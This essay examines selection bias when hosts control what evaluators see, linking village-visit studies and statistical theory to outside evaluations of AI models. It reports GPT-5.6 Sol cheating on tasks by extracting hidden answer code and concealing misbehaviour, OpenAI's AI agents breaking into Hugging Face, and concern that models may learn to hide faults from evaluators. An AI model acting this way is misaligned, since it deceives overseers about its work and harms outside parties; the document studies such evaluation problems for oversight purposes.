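# Selection bias when AI developers control what outside evaluators can see

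## What an evaluated organisation can choose on the evaluator's behalf

Selection bias arises when what gets into a sample is related to what someone wants to measure. Evaluations are prone to it whenever the organisation being evaluated picks the sites, people, records or dates that the evaluator sees. Development researchers have written about this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to aid programmes and village visits. It now also affects tests of artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable models decide which outsiders may examine them and on what terms.

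When an evaluator visits villages, an aid agency or a government department sends the car and decides where it will stop. Some hosts stop at the same place every time. *Rural Poverty Unperceived* (Chambers, 1980), a study of what visitors to the countryside fail to see, reprints the economist J. K. Galbraith's story of Lyndon Johnson's visit to a village near Agra in northern India in the spring of 1961, when Johnson was US vice president. Johnson saw clean streets, handicrafts and up-to-date farming. Dwight Eisenhower had seen the same village a year or two before, though India had several hundred thousand others. Johnson demanded to see the next village, a mile or two away. His hosts protested that it was not ready for him but gave way, and Galbraith judged that nothing major had changed there in a thousand years.

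In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR remote access to the finished model and to a version with fewer restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide, and written answers to a questionnaire. This is more than an ordinary customer gets, but OpenAI decided what METR received, and the model itself stayed with OpenAI.

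### Population, sampling frame and sample

The population is everything that a claim is about, such as all the villages in a programme or all the work that people give a model in a month. The sample is the part that the evaluator examines, and the sampling frame is the list she can draw it from. However carefully she draws the sample, it will never include anything missing from the list.

Two British Members of Parliament encountered this problem at the Anand dairy cooperatives in India in February 1979. Inside a milk collection centre, they found a photograph of the British prime minister, James Callaghan, visiting the same centre. Their hosts offered them a second centre, where they found a photograph of another British minister on her visit. The MPs had doubled their sample, but they were still seeing only places their hosts chose to show visitors, whereas Johnson, at Agra, had gone outside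 the hosts' selection.

Gaps in a sampling frame bias the results only if the omitted cases differ from the included ones in what is being measured. If an agency's list omits villages without a paved road, and people there are poorer, visits to the listed villages will understate poverty, and twenty more visits to villages on the list will not correct this. If the list instead omitted every village whose name begins with K, the visits would probably still give a fair picture.

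Evaluators can also introduce selection bias themselves when they decide how to handle their data. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. Discarding them raised it to 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, because the discarded attempts included all the data on several of the informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

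### Models, deployed systems and versions

Describing what an AI evaluator has examined takes some care, because a model is different from a system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained artefact, meaning a neural network with its architecture and its weights (the numbers set by training). A system is an application built around that model, with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems, and their risks can differ considerably. The deployed system is the model as people use it, together with its instructions, tools, filters and monitoring.

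Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. An outside evaluator (a person or body separate from the developer) may receive an early checkpoint, a late one or the final one. The evaluator usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which sends requests to the developer's computers and returns the model's output. Some evaluators also receive a safeguards-off variant, in which the developer has removed refusals or filters, because a refusal to help with a dangerous task does not show whether the model could do it. OpenAI supplied METR with one such variant, called "railfree".

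The right version to test depends on the claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, suggests that a version with limited safety training may help an assessor who wants to test underlying capabilities, while people who try to break the safeguards need a version with representative safeguards. A result from a version without safeguards is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will meet a refusal, and a refusal from the public product is poor evidence that the underlying model lacks the capability.

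All of this is developer-controlled access, meaning access to an AI system, its records or its makers only on terms the developer sets. Not every evaluation depends on such access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen past evaluations and marks three of them "no company involvement". Those three evaluated DeepSeek or Qwen models, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The other twelve were partnerships with the developer.

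### Five things the host can choose

An evaluated organisation can choose what to show the evaluator, who speaks to them, which records to hand over, when the evaluation happens, and what the evaluator may publish.

The most visible of these choices is what to show the evaluator. Chambers describes the showpiece project, a well-groomed model village with extra staff and support, at a comfortable distance from headquarters. An AI developer similarly chooses which version of a model to provide for testing. In early 2025, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI supplied a week before release, according to a copy of METR's report on the Longterm Wiki. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, which removes one difference between what is tested and what is sold, though the difference between a model behind an API and a deployed system remains.

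An evaluated organisation can also choose who speaks to the evaluator. The members of a showpiece project are briefed on what to say, and successive visitors meet the same people. An AI developer can supply answers instead of people to talk to, as OpenAI did with the questionnaire, or it can let evaluators speak only with staff it has approved in advance. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, METR set out what an outside investigator of such incidents would need. The Decoder reports that the list includes the ability to interview staff, complete transcripts and the means to run the models involved.

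Too many records can mislead an evaluator, as can missing ones. Visitors to famous rural projects, Chambers writes, go home with research papers and annual reports that they will never read. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR's own measurement was unusable, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks. That judgement may well be right, but it rested partly on evidence supplied by the company under evaluation.

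The Hugging Face inquiry shows how much an investigation's findings can depend on which records the investigators receive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their work, supplied by OpenAI. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all. They told the company that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with a broader set. On that visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

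The timing of a visit affects how much rural poverty outsiders see. In much of the tropics, the hardest months come during the rains, before the first harvest, when food is short and illness is common. Outsiders mostly travel in the dry season, when the roads are open and people have eaten. This can happen without anyone planning it, but a host who invites visitors after the harvest benefits from it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI set the scope as June 26 to July 13, 2026, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. More generally, the Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results, which leaves the developer to judge when that is.

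Control over publication applies to the findings after an evaluation, so it can distort the public record even when the sample was sound. Chambers describes a social restraint on village visits, where senior officials visiting junior ones may not wish to expose a programme's failures. AI evaluators can be restrained by contract. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had accepted the same condition for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that the review would cover only confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also warns readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Companies sometimes remove little. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation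 of the earlier GPT-5, lists the removed material as details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

Earlier in 2026, METR had obtained better terms for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did not need the companies' approval, but each company could redact its own information. Each could also leave the assessment silently at any point before it cleared that information for release. Readers would not know that a company had left, and the company with the most embarrassing results would have the strongest reason to leave.

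### Staging, convenience and dependence

People often confuse three complaints about such arrangements: that the host staged the visit, that practical limits reduced its scope, and that the evaluator depends on the host for money.

Staging means that the host selects or prepares what the evaluator sees to give a better impression than the whole would. The village near Agra looks like an example. Even then, the motive can be fairly innocent, since a showpiece also gives the host something to show visitors. METR's account of the Hugging Face inquiry does not read like a description of staging. It calls OpenAI very forthcoming, and OpenAI twice asked the investigators back.

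Selection for convenience or security involves no wish to mislead. *Poverty Unperceived* (Chambers, 2006) added security to Chambers's earlier list of biases in rural visits, and noted that United Nations staff's insurance may not cover trips to villages. In Kabul that year, Chambers heard of an adviser who, after three months in the country, knew only his guesthouse, the UN compound and the road between them.

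AI developers have their own security reasons for limiting access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, rate even ordinary querying of a model as a medium theft risk, because someone can train a copy on the answers. They recommend interfaces tailored to the agreed task, information on a need-to-know basis, time limits on attempts to break the safeguards, and credentials that expire automatically. The concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But each recommended precaution also determines what the evaluator can observe.

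Staging and convenience can therefore produce the same error, because selection bias depends on whether the missing part differs from the part on view, regardless of the host's motive. The poorest households are missing from the sample whether an official steers visitors away from them or a flooded road cuts them off. Likewise, if a model does its worst damage when it has tools and network access, a test without them will miss that damage, whether the developer withheld the tools to look good or to keep intruders out.

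People can fail to notice that they are seeing a skewed sample. In western Kenya, junior agricultural and home economics staff each surveyed a random sample of 100 households in the area where they already worked. They all thought their samples were biased against the more progressive and better-educated families. One man complained that his 100 households had only one exotic grade cow between them, but the area actually had only one for every 200 households. He was used to the skewed sample he saw on his daily rounds, so the random one looked wrong to him. Chambers accepts that this may have been a one-off, but thinks it more likely that local staff generally underestimate the poverty around them.

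The remedy does depend on the host's motive. An insurance rule doesn't change in response to questions, so an evaluator who knows the rule can identify the villages it excludes and perhaps learn about them by other means. A host who stages a visit can hide whatever the evaluator has just asked about. A choice made for convenience can also make the host look worse, as when an early checkpoint performs worse than the product that customers later get.

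Financial dependence is a separate problem from selection bias, because it can lead an evaluator to describe the evidence too kindly even when the sample is random. An evaluator with no money at stake can still receive a badly skewed sample. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of models. That use was worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face inquiry, which is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR reported raising in six months of 2026. The need for future access is probably a stronger influence. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with companies, that this affected which redactions it contested in the four-company report, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stands by its conclusions.

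How much this weakens a result depends on the claim the result is used to support. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports such faults would probably notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that training had taught it to hide them. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The tests would show what one version did on METR's tasks, but not what the model does at work inside the company. Village visits and AI evaluations both raise the question of when a result from a supplied sample supports a claim about ordinary operation.

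## Theory: how much a chosen sample can mislead

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, with selection bias as one of its three terms:

error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. It measures how much people, villages or conversations differ on that outcome. If all staff would give the same answer, σ is zero and one interview is enough. The middle term depends only on f, the share of the population in the sample. It is about 4.4 when the sample is a twentieth of the population, 1 when it is half, and zero when it is the whole population.

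ρ measures the selection bias. It is the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and a variable that is 1 for members in the sample and 0 for everyone else. If ρ is positive, members with high values are more likely to be in the sample, so the sample average is too high. Random sampling keeps ρ small, typically around 1/√(N − 1) for a population of N, though it does not make ρ exactly zero in any one draw.

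The formula is pure algebra, so it holds whether chance, convenience or a press officer chose the sample.

### Fifty approved interviews

Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 people, 200 of whom know of a serious problem. The company lets an outside evaluator speak to 50 pre-approved staff, five of whom know of it. (OpenAI has used pre-approval, but these numbers are invented.) Everyone answers honestly. The evaluator concludes that 10% of staff know of the problem, when the true figure is 20%.

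Here f is 0.05, which makes the middle term √19, or about 4.36. For a yes-or-no question with a true share of 20%, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The error is −0.10, so the correlation must be −0.10 / (4.36 × 0.4), or about −0.057.

Most researchers would ignore a correlation that small, but here it halves the estimate. It is also halfway to the most negative value possible in this example. With 50 people chosen out of 1,000, the correlation could not have fallen below about −0.115, the value it would take if nobody on the company's list knew anything.

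Meng converts errors like this into an effective sample size, the number of random interviews that would be equally accurate on average. The error here is ten percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 16 people (0.4/√16). The 50 interviews therefore have an effective sample size of about 16.

More interviews from the same list do not reduce the bias. If the evaluator has time for only ten of the 50 people and picks them at random, her estimates will scatter around 10%, typically missing it by about nine points. If she interviews all 50, the scatter disappears and she gets exactly 10%, which is still ten points too low. She may also be more confident than before, because the textbook formula for 50 random interviews gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%, which excludes the true 20%. A longer list would not help either if the company drew it up in the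 same way. Had it approved 500 people, 50 of whom knew, interviewing all 500 would also be only about as accurate as interviewing 16 people chosen at random from everyone.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Self-reported support for Donald Trump in a large survey implied a correlation ρ of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The calculation depends only on f and ρ, so it also applies to a developer that shares 1% of a month's conversations. If that selection has the same slight skew, the evaluator has the equivalent of about 400 random conversations, no matter how many she received.

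Surveys have shown the effect in practice. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of first COVID-19 doses in India with a benchmark from CoWIN, the country's vaccination records. Both surveys overstated uptake between May and September 2021. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, had a larger error than the smaller one, with a median sample of 2,700.

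The formula does not cover every kind of error. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier use of Meng's framework on US vaccination surveys, objects that it leaves out every source of survey error except sampling bias. Meng partly accepts this, since he requires the recorded answers to be trustworthy. If two of the five people who know of the problem keep quiet in front of the evaluator, her estimate falls four points to 6%, and this extra error comes from their silence, not from who was on the list. This seems a serious limitation for staff interviews, where people have jobs to protect.

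A bigger difficulty is that an evaluator cannot calculate ρ from her own sample, because inclusion is 1 for everything in it and a correlation requires variation. Meng could calculate ρ for Trump voters only because the election revealed the true result. He suggests using correlations from similar past cases as a rough guide, and testing how much a conclusion changes across plausible values. AI evaluators have few past cases to use, because each one requires someone to have examined both the developer's selection and a random sample from the same company.

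### Finding a fault and finding none

Evaluators often want to know whether a serious problem exists, not how many people know of it. If the problem exists, even a badly chosen sample can reveal it. One employee who describes it convincingly is enough, no matter who selected her. Similarly, METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests is not doubtful just because OpenAI supplied the model. Selection still matters for estimating how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

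A clean result is different, because its value depends on how likely the sample was to reveal a fault. In the company above, ten interviews with randomly chosen staff would have about an 89% chance of reaching at least one person who knew, compared with about 69% for ten interviews from the approved list. If the company had screened the list more carefully and left only two such people on it, the chance would be 36%.

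Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking a fault is 50% likely, and she never gets a false alarm. Out of 200 companies like this one, 100 would have a fault and 100 would not. If a random sample would reveal a fault 90% of the time, ten of the faulty companies pass the evaluation along with all 100 sound ones, so a clean result leaves a 10 in 110 chance of a fault, or 9%. If the sample the company supplies would reveal a fault only 30% of the time, 70 of the faulty companies pass, and the chance is 70 in 170, or 41%, not far below the 50% she started with. If nobody on the company's list knew about the fault, a clean result would leave the chance at 50%.

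Under the same assumptions, a fault found in either sample is conclusive. Real evaluations do produce false alarms, for instance when the developer fixes a fault in the supplied version before release. If a sound company would fail 5% of the time, finding a fault raises the evaluator's belief that the company is unsound to 86% with the poor sample and 95% with the random sample. Finding a fault in the poor sample is therefore still much stronger evidence than finding none.

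The evaluator will seldom know whether her chance of detecting a fault was 30% or 90%. The detection rate matters only when a fault exists, so she should ask how a company *with* a fault would have chosen the sample. If companies with something to hide choose their lists more carefully, the midpoint would give too much weight to how sound companies behave.

### When to treat silence as bad news

An evaluator can also learn from what the host withholds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes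 that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst consistent with what he tells them, the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

Economists call this result unravelling. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) credits it to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, another economist, who published in the same year. In a simple example, many developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

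Grossman's argument holds only if the seller knows the quality, buyers know that he knows, and anyone can check his statement afterwards with almost no effort or expense. Grossman's own counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, which no patient can verify. Many claims about AI safety are also hard to verify. A developer can prove that it ran a particular test and got a particular score, but it would have much more trouble proving that its monitoring is effective.

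Unravelling also requires readers to know that something is missing. If a company can leave an assessment silently, as companies could in METR's four-company report, readers cannot draw conclusions from its silence because they never knew it was involved.

Even when readers notice the silence, it may have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. In models that developed from his paper, investors are unsure whether the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news.

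How much silence lowers readers' estimate of a developer depends on how common innocent reasons for silence are. Suppose that half of the imaginary developers never ran the safety test, for reasons unrelated to how they would have scored, and that readers cannot tell which half. The process now stops early. Developers that score below about 41 keep quiet, and readers who reason correctly value a silent developer at 41 too. That is only somewhat below the average of 50, because about 71% of the silent developers have no result to hide. If only one developer in ten never ran the test, the value readers assign to a silent developer drops to 24.

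A developer may also have an innocent reason to withhold information it has, because releasing it would weaken security or reveal trade secrets. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses a mixture of sensitive and harmless information to explain why firms disclose selectively. How much an evaluator can infer from a refusal depends on how often a developer with nothing to hide would refuse the same request. Suppose she initially thinks a fault is 50% likely, and that a developer with a fault would refuse 80% of the time. If a sound developer would refuse 60% of the time, because the request really is risky, a refusal raises her estimate only to 57%. If a sound developer would refuse just 10% of the time, it rises to 89%.

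An evaluator can infer little about a developer's results from a refusal based on a rule that the developer adopted before it had any results and applies to every outsider. She can infer more if the refusal comes after the results or covers only some of them. She can also change the request so that the developer would need a different reason to refuse. If it won't send transcripts outside the company for security reasons, she can offer to read them on its premises, as METR's investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. If it wants to protect its training methods, she can ask how many incidents it has recorded, which reveals little about the methods.

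When a developer refuses access for an innocent reason, the refusal may not suggest that there is a fault. But it still makes a clean result weaker evidence, because it lowers the chance that the evaluator would have found a fault if there were one.

### When the evaluator knows about the selection

So far, the host's choices have mostly hurt the evaluator. But Di Tillio and colleagues find that she can sometimes do better with a selected sample than with a random one of the same size, provided she knows how the host selected it.

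In their main model, the evaluator wants to learn one unknown quantity, such as the effect of a programme. Each observation is that quantity plus random noise. The host looks at k observations and shows her the n highest. Because she knows k, she can correct for the upward bias in what she sees. Her accuracy then depends on how much scatter remains after the correction.

Suppose an agency visits ten villages and shows the evaluator only the one with the best result. Village results differ from the programme's true effect by luck, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of five points. The best of ten will be 7.7 points too high on average, and so will the evaluator's estimate if she thinks the village is typical. But the best of ten varies less from one set of villages to another than a single village's result does, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.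 If she knows she saw the best of ten, she can therefore subtract 7.7 and get a better estimate than one random village would have given her. The same correction applies when a developer submits the best of several model variants.

Whether the evaluator gains from selection depends on the distribution of the noise. If the noise is normal, extreme results are rare enough that the best of many draws varies less than a single draw. If it is exponential, large values are more common and the best draw varies more. With a standard deviation of five points, the best of ten exponential draws has a standard deviation of about 6.2, so the evaluator would have been better off with a random village. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two. Selection shifts its results upwards without changing their scatter, so a fully informed evaluator neither gains nor loses. For a single observation, Di Tillio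 and colleagues prove that more selection always helps if −log F is logconcave, where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, and always harms if it is logconvex. Roughly, selection helps when the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel.

How the host selects also matters. An agency might drop every village below some threshold and show the evaluator one of the rest. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation and find that it harms the evaluator even when noise is normally distributed, a case in which seeing the best of ten villages would help her. When the threshold is high, good and bad programmes both produce results just above it, so the results are less useful for telling the programmes apart. The number of dropped villages would be informative, because a bad programme has more of them, but the evaluator in this model doesn't see it. If a company makes a list of approved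 staff simply by removing anyone who might cause trouble, the list may well resemble truncation more than a best-of-ten selection.

Selection by opposing sides can make a sample more informative than a random one. In some trials, the prosecution and the defence can each strike some potential jurors. If each side removes the jurors least favourable to it, the judge is left with the middle opinion, which is more informative than a random juror's when the noise is normally distributed. An evaluation could copy this by letting the developer and one of its critics each strike names from a full staff list. That would presumably work only if both knew the staff well enough to predict what each person would say, and critics outside the company usually don't.

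These results should probably not reassure evaluators much, because the benefits depend on knowing k. Small mistakes about k are tolerable. In the village example, if the agency had visited 30 villages, an evaluator who assumed ten would overestimate the effect by about 2.5 points on average, but would still typically be closer to the truth than with one random village. Di Tillio and colleagues warn that larger uncertainty about k tends to harm the evaluator, and leave a full account of its effects as an open problem.

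Selection can help or harm an evaluator who doesn't suspect it. Suppose she must approve or reject a programme, and the agency shows her the better of two results without telling her about the other. If the noise is symmetric and she started out undecided, the extra bad programmes she approves exactly offset the extra good ones. If she started out slightly sceptical, she gains, because the favourable evidence makes up for her caution. But as the number of hidden results grows, she ends up approving everything, which makes the evaluation worthless.

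The model also assumes that all the observations, shown and hidden, reflect the same underlying quantity. This assumption fails in the staff example, because only one team may know about the problem, and no adjustment to the other teams' answers will reveal it. The model therefore fits a developer that shows its luckiest test runs better than one that hides a whole department.

Di Tillio and colleagues find a reason for an evaluator to ask for less evidence. If the developer can submit as much as it likes, unravelling leads it to submit everything, and the evaluator has to read it all. When the developer can easily gather results, and their noise is of a suitable kind, such as normal noise, she can do better by committing to read only one. The developer then has a reason to gather many results and submit the best, which is informative once she allows for the selection. Evaluators who receive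 more reports than they will read might do better to ask for a single result, as long as they can work out how many it was chosen from.

### Tests that the developer cannot predict

In all these models, the host chooses from things that already exist. An AI developer can also change its AI model once it knows what the evaluator will test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when the evaluator knows less than the developer about which tasks matter. For example, the developer may have private safety tests that the evaluator has never heard of.

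If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best to train for those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed set can guarantee the best outcome for society, because there could always be an important task outside it. This holds even if the developer never sees the individual test questions, because knowing the kind of task is enough to train for it.

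Their remedy is to keep the list private and score the model on a task drawn from it at random. The developer then has to train for every task it thinks might be on the list. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will prepare for tasks she could never have set. The remaining loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the real importance of each task, where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. So a well-informed developer that believes the evaluator is equally well informed will train for roughly what society needs.

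This protection weakens as the evaluator reveals tasks, because each one helps the developer guess the rest. But she will want to use several, since a score on a single task is very noisy. In one version of the model, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to m/(m + T), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and T is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds if she reveals eight tasks per round, or after 400 rounds if she reveals one.

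Replacing old tasks with similar ones does not solve this, because the developer learns which kinds of task the evaluator favours. The evaluator has to find out which kinds she has been missing, for instance from reports of failures in use, and change the mix. Truong and colleagues simulated the process with tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an evaluator who knew of 90 of the 400 tasks. The gap between the developer's model and the best one for society kept growing if the mix was never corrected, but grew at first and then shrank if it was. The worst results came from revealing many tasks per round and seldom correcting the mix, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

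The simulation supports the mathematics but is not evidence about how real developers behave. The result depends on what developers believe about the evaluator's list, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs can't always be measured. They also note that private tests are harder for the public to check, so an evaluator who hides her tasks from the developer is asking everyone else to trust her.

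A more serious problem for developer-controlled access is that this theoretical model assumes the developer releases the same AI model it submits for testing. A developer that could submit one version and release another would need to make only the submitted version good at everything, and secret tasks would not reveal the switch. Formal research on audits of manipulated models addresses that possibility directly.

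## Field observation: arranged visits and interviews in programme evaluation

An evaluator can correct for selection only if she knows how her host chose the sample. Much of what researchers know about such choices comes from Chambers, who watched officials, consultants and academics, himself included, make brief trips from the city to the countryside. He called this "rural development tourism" and guessed in 1980 that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of these trips took place every day. The more senior the visitors were, the more likely such trips were their only first-hand experience of rural life.

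### Six biases and the direction of each

Spatial bias comes from travelling by car. Visitors start in towns and follow good roads, and wealthier households buy the plots beside those roads because the buses and electricity are there. Chambers quotes M. P. Moore and G. Wickremesinghe, who studied three villages in Sri Lanka where between 14% and 41% of households were poor. A visitor could drive along every road open to cars in those villages and hardly see a poor house. Visitors therefore underestimate poverty and think public services are better than they are. On irrigation schemes the roads often follow the canals, so visitors see the farms at the head of the canal and miss those at the tail, which get less water or none.

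Project bias leaves out places where nothing special is happening. Ministries and charities send visitors where they have money and staff, and researchers follow. In the late 1960s, research on *ujamaa*, Tanzania's programme of communal villages, concentrated on three villages or clusters of villages. These were among the very few in the country with substantial communal farming, so anyone relying on this research could easily have thought the programme was doing much better than it was.

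Person bias has several forms. Village leaders and prosperous farmers speak for everyone, men speak more than women, and visitors meet the people who use a service. At a clinic they won't meet anyone too sick, too poor or too far away to get there, so a clinic that fails to reach the poorest can look as good as one that serves them. They also can't meet people who have died or moved away, who may include the worst off. In the western Kenyan survey described earlier, a home economics worker was appalled by the poverty she found in her own area and explained that the people living in it did not come to her meetings.

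Chambers cites David Leonard's count of visits by agricultural advisers in the same part of Kenya. The 10% of farmers whom Leonard classed as progressive received 57% of the visits, while the 47% who had adopted no innovations received 6%. On average, a progressive farmer got about 45 times as many visits as a farmer who had adopted none.

The dry-season bias described earlier hides debt as well as hunger and illness. Visitors sometimes choose the dry season against their hosts' wishes. When a committee of British MPs planned a winter visit to India, the Indian authorities asked them to postpone because the end of the financial year was near. The MPs got their way and arrived in the cool, dry weeks after the harvest, the least bad time of year for many poor people. Researchers also favour the dry season, for the respectable reason that they don't want to bother farmers at their busiest.

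Diplomatic bias limits what visitors ask and whom they meet. A visitor who has just accepted lunch from prominent villagers will hesitate to ask who goes hungry or to walk over to the poorer quarter. Nobody mentions failures, and her findings shift towards her hosts' account.

Professional bias can make a community look better or worse off than it is. Advisers trained in cash crops are drawn to better-off farmers, while doctors are drawn to the sick and may see more illness than is typical. Specialists tend to miss the links between problems. A doctor may notice that infants are dying without learning that wages have been falling. Daytime visitors during the farming season may also get too bleak a picture, because they meet mostly the old, the sick and the very young while everyone else is in the fields. Despite such exceptions, Chambers thinks the biases mostly hide poverty because they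 reinforce one another.

In 2006 he added the security bias already mentioned, and he also added airports to the spatial biases. In the late 1980s the head of ActionAid, a development charity, had ordered that all its growth projects be within four hours' drive of an airport. He also qualified what he had written about roads. In Ethiopian famines, desperate people often moved to the main roads to look for relief, so a roadside visit could make hunger look more common than it was.

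Diplomatic bias had weakened, because visitors could now ask to meet poor people. But the poor people they met were sometimes practised performers. In one Indian village, visitor after visitor met the same Dalit man (a member of the castes once called untouchable) with the same buffalo, and he dutifully explained how a government programme had helped his family. Chambers had also become more worried about visits that never took place. Aid staff were spending their time in meetings in the capital, and some used the biases of arranged visits as an excuse not to go.

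### One visit from itinerary to report

Suppose an aid official spends a day visiting a new irrigation scheme to find out how many households it has helped. The visit follows a sketch by Chambers, but the numbers are invented. The scheme covers 10,000 households and has helped 3,600 of them, or 36%. Some households belong to a water users' association and some live near the main road.

| | Association members | Other households |
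|---|---|---|
| Near the road | 900 of 1,000 helped | 1,500 of 3,000 helped |
| Far from the road | 700 of 1,000 helped | 500 of 5,000 helped |

The district office makes a reasonable plan to visit two villages, one near the road and one far from it. A telephone call delays the visitor's departure, and her convoy is slow. (One road inspection in Indonesia drew 47 vehicles, which took three hours to cross a single river by ferry.) To save time, her hosts drop the distant village, so she visits only the one near the road, where the scheme has helped 60% of households.

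The village welcomes a visiting engineer with garlands and speeches. Members of the association, in their best clothes, are waiting to answer her questions. The scheme has helped 90% of them, and they tell her so. Because she is an engineer, she asks about water and not about debt, and she asks less as the afternoon gets hotter. People talk more freely after dark, but by then she is at a guest house in town. She reports that nine in ten of the farmers she met have benefited, which a ministry summary shortens to nine in ten farmers.

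Everyone told her the truth, but her estimate was two and a half times the real figure of 36%. She needed to correct both biases to get close to that figure, and correcting only one would have helped less than she might expect. Choosing villages at random but still meeting only association members would have given her an estimate of about 80%, while staying near the road but calling on households at random would have given her 60%.

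Chambers thinks villagers also tell visitors prudent or hopeful lies, which a visitor in a hurry cannot check. Hosts may also steer what visitors see. Around 1990 he joined a World Bank visitor at Maheshwaram, a soil conservation programme about an hour's drive from Hyderabad airport in India. The staff had so many guests that they offered a "two-hour treatment" and a "four-hour treatment". The programme's earthworks were causing the erosion they were meant to prevent, but the route followed flat ridges, and visitors could see the damage from only one point. As the party passed that point, an official pointed out something on the other side of the road, and the same thing happened on the way back.

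The visitor, who had experience of such tours, kept asking to meet a farmer, but this was difficult to arrange. Chambers doesn't claim to know why. Farmers may have been tired of visitors, or officials, if they knew about the damage, may have feared what farmers would say. The visitor saw none of the damage in four hours.

### Why formal evaluations can overstate benefits

Funded evaluations that use questionnaires can go wrong in similar ways. Michael Bamberger, an evaluation specialist, argued in 2009 that common evaluation designs overstate the benefits of development programmes. He blamed tight budgets, short deadlines, missing baselines (measurements from before a programme began) and the choice of whom to interview.

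Limited money and time can bias an evaluation because the people a programme failed are often the most expensive to find. Suppose 100 families join a loan scheme. Sixty stay and gain $50 each, while 40 drop out in debt, having lost $30 each. An evaluator with three days interviews only the families still on the register and reports an average gain of $50, but the average gain across all 100 families is $18.

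A missing baseline causes a different error. An evaluator who arrives at the end, with no record of earlier incomes, may credit a programme with a gap that existed before it began. For example, members of a dairy cooperative might earn $120 a month while their neighbours earn $100. People too poor to own a cow could never have joined, so the members may have been better off from the start. If they earned $115 before the cooperative existed, when their neighbours earned $100, only $5 of the $20 gap is new.

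Chambers gives a large example from India, the Integrated Rural Development Programme, which had supplied the Dalit man's buffalo. Evaluators surveyed the programme many times, but in 1990 the economist Jean Drèze argued that their questionnaires had built-in positive biases. Researchers who spent long periods in villages often found that the programme did more harm than good.

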